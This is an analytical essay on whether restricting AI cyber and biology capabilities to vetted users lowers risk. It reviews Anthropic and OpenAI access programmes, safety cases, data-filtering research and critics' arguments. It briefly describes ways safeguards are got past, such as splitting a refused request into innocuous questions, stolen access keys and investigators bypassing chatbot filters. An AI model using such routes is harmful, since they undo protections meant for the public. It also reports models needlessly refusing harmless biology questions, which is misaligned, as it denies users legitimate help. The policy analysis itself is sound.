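# Does limiting dangerous AI capabilities to vetted experts reduce risk?

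## How vetted access works and what is claimed for it

Vetted access means giving an AI capability only to people or organisations that have passed a check of their identity, purpose or background. Developers use it mainly in cybersecurity and biology, where the strongest models that can help professionals protect people could also help others do great damage. Users who have not passed the check get the same model with filters switched on, a weaker model, or no access. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies that run several such programmes, argue that vetted access keeps the danger low while still giving researchers and defenders the help they need.

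OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how vetted access works. A user asks GPT-5.5 to write and document an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Security teams write exploits to confirm that a repair works, but criminals also write them to break in. An ordinary user gets a warning that the system has flagged the chat, or an offer of something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. A user whom OpenAI has approved gets the exploit, a vulnerable test server and a set of instructions. If the approved user then asks to run the exploit against a live target, GPT-5.5 declines. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that OpenAI gave to a smaller group, builds the attack and demonstrates it by breaking into a test service.

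Some requests to AI models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate work and harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone who has stolen it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of the same difficulty in biology. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

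Developers normally guard against such requests in two ways. They train the model to refuse, and they run classifiers, automated filters that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. When a biology classifier is triggered on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. An exemption loosens these classifiers and refusals for an approved user. Such loosening can be the only difference between a public product and a restricted one. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and differ in how much their classifiers block.

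The exemption is worth guarding because of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI system than with other available means. If a textbook or a free model would serve as well, there would be little point in checking users' identities. Anthropic judged from its own tests that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon.

### Anthropic's programme for security work

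Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has the most detailed public rules for vetted access. The company reorganised it into three tiers on 6 October 2026, and each tier loosens the cyber safeguards on recent Claude models by a different amount. Safeguards in other fields, including biology, stay the same.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, building offensive tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
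| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present because of demand | None |

Defense Access is easy to get for applicants who can prove their identity. An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, describes the security work in question and accepts the terms. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both then get looser safeguards on models including the Mythos line. As of April 2026, Anthropic had decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview and confined it to "a limited set of partners". By the autumn, an independent bug hunter with an ordinary paid subscription could apply for access to its successors, though not for the offensive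 work that the upper tiers permit.

Red Team Access requires more proof, which varies by type of applicant. A penetration testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference, work order or test report. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name the team and its lead, give an approximate headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and provide certificates, published work or a redacted report. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee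 approval. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, and the applicant must show that it has authority to test the kind of system involved and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval covers an organisation's own security work. Using the model to serve customers requires separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let customers prompt the model themselves.

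Anthropic also keeps records of what enrolled users do so that it can watch for misuse. Automated systems flag possible misuse, and people review the flags. Most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, cannot join yet because Bedrock does not support that human review. However, organisations that already hold an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models may keep it for internal work, which presumably leaves Anthropic with fewer records to review if something goes wrong there.

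The value of these conditions depends on which ones Anthropic checks and which it takes on trust. It checks identity documents, business registrations and professional credentials. It prefers evidence it can trace to a public registry or an issuer's page, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Applicants only attest that they meet other conditions, which in the upper two tiers are phishing-resistant sign-in methods, regular replacement of access keys, company accounts and devices, controls on outbound network traffic, and background checks on staff. Software backs up part of this attestation. A workspace on Anthropic's developer console stays inactive until its settings comply, and an organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. But no setting can confirm that an employer ran a background check, and Anthropic's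 published rules set no standard for what one must cover.

An administrator may add people later without a new application if they belong to the named team and meet the tier's security requirements. In effect, Anthropic vets the organisation and the applicant, and the organisation is responsible for everyone else.

### Other programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. It has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of the time, completed 1.5% of these requests under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber,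 the specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

Blue access removed the external filters but left the model's trained refusals in place, and on requests this serious those refusals evidently did nearly all the blocking. The test is OpenAI's own and measures how often the model complies. On ExploitBench, a hard test of turning a browser flaw into a full attack, the general model did better than the specialised one under standard conditions. Red users therefore mostly get a model that will comply with their requests, and the programme's risk lies largely with the organisations that hold Red approval.

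OpenAI's checks resemble Anthropic's. According to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form, the identity company Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then reviews the organisation's suitability. Red organisations must enforce single sign-on. Access to the strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval, and by default the model accepts programmatic requests only from approved network addresses. Individuals in the Blue tier must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. OpenAI also keeps standard safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for Blue users.

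In biology, OpenAI deals with institutions. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models. Applicants need a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The conditions on staff conduct are again warranties. The customer declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct, "background checks where appropriate" and a named person who watches for insider threats, meaning people who use properly granted access to cause harm. It also promises to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. A separate program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives select institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons.

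GPT-Rosalind is a family of models that OpenAI built for life-science research. At launch, the models were available only to vetted enterprise customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI has since extended access to laboratories at US universities. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work, with stricter monitoring, and a Research tier with stronger models. Anthropic moved more slowly. In August 2026, its Fable models still blocked professional biology, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, and the company had just enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government.

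An outside proposal would check more closely what the applicant wants to do. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. They sort specialised tools, such as models that design proteins or predict how a virus will behave, into four levels of risk. The check depends on the level and on the kind of access. At level 4, a person who wants to download the full model must have a specific project that requires it, while a person who only wants to send requests to a copy on the developer's computers needs a legitimate reason. At every level above the lowest, this hosted access requires a check one step lighter than a download does.

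The discount applies because a host can watch how people use a tool, screen their requests and cut them off. Someone with the full files can remove the safeguards and pass the model on, and nobody can recall it. The company programmes described above all have the advantage of keeping the model on hosted services. Carter and Butchello suggest checks that range from an automated look at an email address, through a video call or identity document and a search for publications, to grant papers and a conversation with a colleague who knows the project. None of these checks covers criminal records. Carter and Butchello also worry about rejecting legitimate users, because measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

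### What the companies claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a published example that relies on approved users, and it concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy allowed it to give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if it could demonstrate that other controls "will provide equivalent levels of assurance". The report lists seven ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model. One is to abuse the exemption for trusted users, either by winning approval or by exploiting an approved customer, for example by stealing an access key. Anthropic judged this "overall unlikely", citing its vetting and monitoring of trusted customers, the security it requires of them, and its monitoring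 for leaked keys.

There is much less evidence for that judgement than for the classifiers. Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifiers in a public contest, in which people tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, four got through all eight, and each took at least an estimated 33 hours. The published report describes no comparable trial of the vetting, such as submitting false applications to see how many would pass. The two routes it names also do not clearly cover a scientist at an approved laboratory who decides to cause harm or who has an accident. Anthropic acknowledged the limits of the exercise and called its reading of the standard "largely qualitative". For a later model, the outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also found that Anthropic's assessment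 of chemical and biological risk rested largely on subjective evidence, and it called for independent verification.

On its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI writes that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but that, together with its other safeguards, they "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm".

Taken apart, the claim that vetted access keeps the danger low comes to four statements, each of which could be false while the others are true:

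1. The check admits few people who mean harm.
2. Outsiders cannot get in with a false identity or with somebody else's account or key.
3. Approved users do not leak the capability, turn it to harm later or cause accidents with it.
4. When misuse does happen, somebody notices in time to stop it.

Harmful applicants, intruders and approved users who misuse their access are separate routes to the same harm, so their risks add up. Even excellent security against intruders does not stop an approved employee from causing harm. Detection, by contrast, reduces the risk on every route, provided that the misuse leaves a trace in the records and the review finishes before the harm is done.

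The current rules support these claims unevenly. Identity documents, registries and hardware keys are used to control who gets access, but oversight of what approved people do afterwards depends mostly on their employers' attestations and on monitoring. Companies have also had lapses in their own practice. Anthropic let roughly 50,000 contractors, vetted by outside vendors, work for eleven months without its biology classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

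### Compared with what?

Even if all four statements were true, whether vetted access reduces risk would depend on which of the three obvious alternatives it is compared with.

One alternative to vetted access is open release, in which the developer publishes an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Vetted access compares well with this because it keeps the capability from nearly everyone who might misuse it. The size of the benefit depends on what other models are available. When OpenAI launched its programme, it expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. The commentator on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* thought this had already happened, and said the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was equal to Mythos 5. If that is right, restricting Mythos 5 withholds little from attackers.

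Vetted access can also be compared with general release with classifiers on for everyone and no exemptions. In this comparison, vetted access directly adds risk because some people face fewer filters. Anthropic's standard of equivalent assurance is demanding here, since vetting and monitoring those few users would have to protect as well as the classifiers do for everyone else. But vetted access can also reduce risk indirectly. A company that can exempt professionals from the filters can more easily keep them broad for the public, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic also argued that people with a legitimate need will put less effort into jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past the safeguards, if they can apply for an exception. There is evidence of that need in cybersecurity, where Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted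 new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates.

The last alternative is to release the capability to nobody. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when, according to Axios, it delayed its model Astra after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. Compared with no release, any harm done through an approved user is added harm, so vetted access reduces risk only if approved users prevent more harm than the access causes. In cybersecurity they might, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. OpenAI makes this argument when it writes that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare". In biology the benefit is less direct. Vaccines and other countermeasures protect against pathogens, but much of what approved researchers would do with the models is ordinary medicine, such as developing better blood pressure drugs, which doesn't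 help contain an outbreak.

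## The case for giving the capability to approved users only

Supporters of vetted access mostly argue against general release with the same filters for everyone. Filters work on the text of requests and answers, which in biology and cybersecurity often does not show whether the person asking is dangerous.

### The dual-use argument

Wybitul (2025) makes this argument most fully in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. The paper starts with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. Both ask in the same words, so a system that judges only the words has to treat them alike. It can refuse and fail the vaccine developer, which Wybitul calls an over-refusal, or answer and help the attacker, which is an under-refusal.

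An attacker can take a plainly harmful request that a model would refuse and break it into a series of ordinary-looking questions. The model may well answer every one, and the attacker can then put the answers together.

According to Wybitul, closer reading of requests would not reliably separate legitimate users from attackers. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, but then vaccine developers lose it too. They can train the model to respond according to how legitimate a request looks, or add classifiers, but both methods depend on what the user typed, and an attacker can claim to work at a vaccine institute. Wybitul therefore treats resistance to jailbreaks as a separate problem, since even a model that nobody could trick would lack information about who is asking and why.

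Finally, some evidence about a user comes from outside the chat and is hard to fake, such as an identity document, a post at a research institution or a government certificate for work with dangerous pathogens. Wybitul proposes that models refuse ambiguous requests by default and open each category of knowledge to people with the matching credential. In an example scheme for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An attacker would then need a real credential rather than just a clever prompt.

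The argument is weakest where it infers purpose from identity. Documents show who is asking, but they show why only indirectly, through the person's job. A biosafety certificate is evidence that its holder can handle a pathogen carefully, but it reveals little about what the holder wants to do with it. Still, credentials only have to be a better guide to intent than the text of the request, and the text is a poor guide for requests like the one about surface proteins.

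Wybitul also estimates how often users would face checks if a badly calibrated system demanded verification for every query related to pathogens. Wybitul used the Anthropic Economic Index, a set of one million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, sorted by topic. Topics containing word stems such as "virus", "genom" and "immune" made up 0.85% of the total, and the same method gave 2.98% for biology of any kind. For comparison, Wybitul notes that existing classifiers wrongly refuse around 0.5% of queries.

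The 0.85% figure is rough. Stems such as "neuro" inflate it by matching topics unrelated to pathogens. The data also leave out companies and laboratories that use the model through its programming interface, where professional biology is probably more common. The burden would also fall unevenly across users, since a virologist's work would trigger the check constantly, though the virologist would have to pass it only once. The estimate supports the claim that the general public would barely notice the checks, but it is not evidence that they would keep attackers out.

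Wybitul argues that offering verification is a clear gain where a model already refuses requests, because users can accept the refusal as before or get checked. Most current programmes fit this case, since they loosen filters for approved users. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer, because developers can make the check strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries", but offers no evidence that any actual check is that strict.

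### Other supporters and their reasons

The output of specialised biological tools can be as hard to judge as the user's intent. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, point out that software which compares a designed protein with known pathogens will miss designs that resemble none of them, and that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a new sequence is harmful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that the tools cannot assess intent or refuse a request, so controls outside the model have to provide most of the protection.

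Feldman and colleagues model their proposal on "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities and watch for odd transactions. A researcher would apply through a university, company or other institution, which would vouch for the person and the project. The host of the tool would refuse anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws, and would then compare what users generate with their stated purpose. A reviewer could quickly clear sequences that look like viral proteins if they came from an influenza vaccine researcher, but would look more closely if the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria. Users who lied about their purpose would therefore still have to keep to it to avoid scrutiny.

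Anthropic came to a similar view after investigating five cases of dual-use biology on its own platform. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) concluded that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, but they cannot do the same for novel compounds that a skilled researcher could develop into either a medicine or a poison. Anthropic argued that because nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from this kind of technical work, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

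This is a good argument that classifiers are not enough, but it doesn't show that vetting would be enough. The users in Anthropic's cases had not gone through a trusted-user programme, so the cases don't test whether such a programme works. The conclusion also covers only how to offer the capability. It leaves open whether anyone should offer it, and a company that sells the capability has a financial interest in the answer.

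Vetting could approve scientists who don't know they are working on weapons. One of Anthropic's own examples is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed their work was basic or defensive science, so they could have described its purpose honestly and passed vetting. Anthropic's answer is to look at the institution as well as the person, retain data on what users do, and keep filters on the most dangerous content.

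Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, called for limiting AI tools of this strength to trusted researchers. Weber, who had read Anthropic's findings before their release, argued that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons and that their scientists must not get such models. But Feldman and colleagues expect vetting to be strongest against people acting alone and weakest against states, which can set up front institutions. A check that stops an unaffiliated amateur may well let through a state-funded laboratory with a website and publications, so it matters which of these adversaries a programme is meant to stop.

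Carter and Butchello say controlled access also makes monitoring and other safeguards possible. Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), would apply such control "in a targeted way to the most powerful models". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise recommends vetting to let some people benefit from a powerful model while exposing less of it to attackers. It suggests that developers review each applicant's intended use, much as universities review dual-use experiments, and check the applicant's past queries as well as identity papers and terrorist lists.

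OpenAI uses the argument to widen access. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the signs that the user is trustworthy and the level of access. OpenAI does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective checks that it can increasingly automate. In April 2026 it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, partly to give defenders a lead over attackers. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* applies the same reasoning to biology, where OpenAI wants frontier AI to "meaningfully advantage" those who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats.

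### How vetting could lower the risk

Supporters often treat four different mechanisms as one: vetting reduces the number of people with access, deters those who have it from misusing it, gives investigators a record, and lets the company withdraw access. These mechanisms depend on different things, and a programme can have some without the others.

*No More, No Less* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people using language models, a small risk in each interaction adds up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million would use a dangerous capability for mass murder. A billion users would include about a thousand such people, while ten thousand users chosen at random would have roughly a 1% chance of including any. On these assumptions, vetting lowers the risk by keeping the group small, even if it reveals nothing about users' character.

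However, real applicants are not a random sample, because people who want to use the capability for harm have a reason to apply. Approved professionals may also be able to do more damage with it than a member of the public could. The benefit shrinks as programmes grow, and both companies are letting theirs grow.

Limiting the number of users also works only if nobody else can get the capability. Anthropic's public Fable 5 has the same capability as the restricted Mythos 5 and relies on safeguards to withhold it. Such safeguards can fail. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, describes how its investigators got past the safeguards of the four most-used chatbots. The scenarios they tested did not involve biology or hacking.

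A more secure design would leave the knowledge out of the public version. Training a separate model for each group of users would do this, but it is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents GRAM, a cheaper method that approximates several separately trained models in a single training run. In one experiment, the researchers confined knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to separate, removable parts of one model. An unapproved user who bypassed the safeguards on a version without the virology part would find little virology knowledge to extract. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

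Vetting can also deter approved users from misusing the capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that societies prevent severe harm partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unappealing, for instance through the threat of prison. A user who has shown a passport knows that the police could trace them, and Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check at under $2. But deterrence fails if users give someone else's identity, don't expect to be caught, or don't mind the penalty. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter a scientist in a government weapons programme, who has little reason to fear prosecution at home, or an attacker who is ready to die.

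Institutions are easier to deter because they have more to lose. Feldman and colleagues propose cutting off any institution that repeatedly vouches for problematic users. Under OpenAI's terms for biology, customers must cover third parties' claims that arise when someone breaks the rules using their credentials, except for government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. Such penalties give employers a reason to do the supervising that AI companies leave to them.

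Investigators need both verified identities and a log of what users did. Monitoring without verified identities, as Feldman and colleagues observe, cannot attribute misuse to anyone, while an identity check without monitoring misses misuse that builds up slowly. The company therefore has to keep the data. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention, under which it keeps no copy of a customer's requests. Someone also has to review the log, and users adapt to what reviewers look for. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs into smaller ones, and lawmakers eventually made the splitting a crime. Users of AI models can split up requests in a similar way. The log also creates a privacy risk because it links named people to their research and can leak or be used for surveillance.

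Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent harm. In one attack that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning can help identify the culprits but cannot prevent the theft. A biological design still requires laboratory work before it can hurt anyone, so monitoring has a better chance of preventing harm in biology than in cybersecurity.

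A company can revoke access only while it hosts the model, and revocation does little if a banned user can return under another name. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. Re-entering a programme that checks documents should be harder, but a banned user can also go to a competitor. Feldman and colleagues therefore propose exclusion lists that companies share, as banks share information about suspicious customers.

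Even a permanent ban does not take back what the user has already obtained. Anthropic banned a subscriber who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

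## The cases for giving it to no one, or to everyone

A company cannot take back what an approved user has learned, which is one reason to keep the most dangerous knowledge from experts too. Critics who favor open access think vetting shuts out too many honest people, and they doubt that AI models are dangerous enough to justify it.

### Withholding it from everyone

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that scientists should not try to establish which viruses could start a new pandemic. He was writing about laboratory research, but the argument also applies to an AI system that could supply the same knowledge. Such knowledge is an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause serious harm once it spreads.

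Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to build a virus from its published genome. They could not use those skills to start a pandemic because nobody knew which virus to build. A small set of experiments could show which, and researchers at one agency planned to identify animal viruses that could cause a pandemic and publish a list ranked by threat. They hoped this would help stop those viruses from spreading to humans.

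Esvelt weighed that benefit against the risk of misuse. Scientists think that the pandemic-capable viruses in nature at any time outnumber the severe natural pandemics in a century by more than a hundred to one. Any one of these viruses therefore has less than a 1% chance of causing a natural pandemic within a century, or about 0.01% a year. Esvelt put the chance of someone deliberately releasing a publicly identified virus at 1% a year, a hundred times higher. So even if identifying a virus let health authorities prevent its natural spread completely, publication would cause about a hundred deaths for every one it prevented.

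The 1% is Esvelt's judgement, based on rare cases such as Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who started the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. If the true figure were 0.1%, publication would still cause ten deaths for each life saved. At 0.01%, deaths would equal lives saved. The calculation also assumes that every would-be attacker can read the result. Using an AI model to give it to one vetted scientist creates a smaller risk, at least until the result leaks from the scientist or the scientist's computer.

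Esvelt thinks governments should hesitate to seek this knowledge even in secret, because they could do little to protect the public with information they had to hide, other countries would suspect a weapons programme, and classified information rarely stays secret for ever. Keeping the number of users small makes a leak less likely in any given year, but a single leak is enough to defeat the restriction. In computer security, researchers can keep a flaw quiet until a repair is ready. Esvelt points out that no comparable repair exists for a fast-spreading virus, because it can reach people before vaccines do.

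The argument covers only a narrow part of biology. Esvelt developed the idea of a CRISPR-based gene drive, which spreads an engineered trait through a wild species, and told nobody until it was clear that such a drive would spread slowly, be easy to detect and be reversible. Esvelt also proposes a treaty against the experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, and says it would not delay vaccines or antiviral drugs. Scientists have built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch, and Esvelt suggested in an interview with MIT News that they could have used the virus to develop a vaccine without revealing how they had obtained it.

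### Removing the data before training

In 2022, Esvelt thought that computers could not yet predict whether a virus was pandemic-capable, and that they would struggle to do so without data from the relevant experiments. If that is right, developers could prevent AI models from gaining this ability by excluding that data from their training.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels and leaving most of it open. The top level covers data that could teach a model how variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Approved researchers could train models on the most sensitive data only inside a secure computing facility, and they could not take out a model trained on high-hazard content. The controls would apply to newly created data, and governments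 would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. The proposal would therefore keep the most sensitive data from the public and from general AI models while letting some experts use it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if sequences proved sufficient for such predictions.

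*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biological questions into three sets and proposes withholding some content from experts as well. The team works mainly at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Esvelt co-founded.

| Set | What it includes | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | Obtaining dangerous live pathogens, evading checks on DNA orders, judging an engineered organism's pandemic potential | Nobody |
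| Biomedical dual-use research | Detailed general methods for engineering viruses | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and general or well-known facts about risky topics | Everyone |

Developers would remove the first set from the training data and also train models to refuse questions about it. Marshall and colleagues make an exception for researchers who check whether the removal worked, so a few vetted people would still need access even to this set. The companies' programmes also block even approved users from getting help with weapons, but they use refusals and filters on a model that may still hold the knowledge.

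### What tests of data removal found

Removing documents on a subject from a language model's training data can keep the model from learning that subject, with little damage to its other abilities. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on dual-use biology. Their stricter filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. On a test that made guessing hard, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

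However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract, so a model that can search the web could look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could do the same search, so the model would add little. That is convincing for single facts, but less so for a model that can explain a paper and combine it with others. The researchers also suggest that a company could make use of this weakness by leaving the knowledge out of its model and connecting the model to a restricted library only for trusted users.

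In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how precisely developers can remove a capability by filtering training data. Their models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology knowledge. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering whole documents did, and harmed biology knowledge less. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at biology.

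Removal also takes away legitimate uses. A model whose medical knowledge has been removed still knows the neighbouring subjects, but a doctor would have no use for it. These tests do not measure what a vaccine developer would lose if virology were removed in the same way.

Developers also cannot find and label every dangerous passage. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested what happens when only some of the hazardous data is labelled, and found that removable model parts took out the capability far better than filtering did. Those parts can be removed for everyone or only for unvetted users.

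Developers usually release specialised biological models for anyone to download. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as those trained with them at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

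Most of that loss concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none for the family that includes influenza. Anyone with the model's files and the missing sequences, most of which are public, could also restore the lost performance for under $80 of computing time. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data, which would again require deciding whom to trust.

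Data removal therefore protects a hosted model better than an open-weight one, because the host can stop users from retraining it. Nobody has shown whether the strongest hosted models reason well enough to work out the missing knowledge from the biology left in their training data, and the models in these tests were too small to settle that.

### Giving it to everyone

In June 2026, an anonymous biologist argued for wide access in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's blog. All technologies have harmful uses, the biologist writes, so people who want to restrict one must show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. The US government once controlled cryptography as a munition, and the biologist thinks people forget failed restrictions like this one because only the successful rules survive.

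The biologist thinks Anthropic has not met this burden, partly because outsiders cannot inspect its tests of biological risk. The biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a test of data analysis in biology that Anthropic does share, and reported several mistakes. One question was about which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from a mouse. Mistakes in one test do not show that Anthropic's other tests are bad, and the biologist concedes that some of the criticisms may be wrong. But the complaint about secrecy is reasonable, and the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos 5.1 also wanted independent verification. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Mechanize, a company that builds training material for AI developers, sponsored the post, and the biologist relies on two of its essays.

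Anthropic reverses the burden of proof. It added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Precaution makes sense where the first serious misuse could be a pandemic, since regulators would have no smaller accidents to learn from. But a company can hardly ever prove that a capable model would help nobody, so this standard could justify restricting almost anything. It would be better to base the decision on measurements of how much the model helps.

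The biologist also argues that dangerous abilities will arrive gradually, giving governments time to respond, because experiments limit the pace of biology however intelligent the researcher is. If so, scientists would also lose less by losing access to a model, since experiments would limit their progress anyway. Yet the biologist believes that AI models could save millions of lives through better biology, and it is hard to see why laboratory work would slow weapon makers so much more than drug developers.

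### Who gets left out, and who decides

The biologist complained that Fable 5 at launch blocked questions about undergraduate coursework and personal health. Other evidence supports the general complaint. Researchers interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggested that safeguards often hindered beneficial work. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 542 questions written by experts, including 144 that any model should answer. Most models answered more than 98% of those 144, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of the dangerous questions, answered only 76.3%. Its needless refusals were concentrated among harmless questions on risky topics, so they would affect a virology student more than a botanist.

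Some of this burden comes from poor calibration. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its treatment of the harmless ones hardly changed. Supporters of vetted access can add that exemptions are meant to spare professionals these refusals, but exemptions help only the people who can get them. The upper security tiers are closed to individuals, and GPT-Rosalind went first to American institutions.

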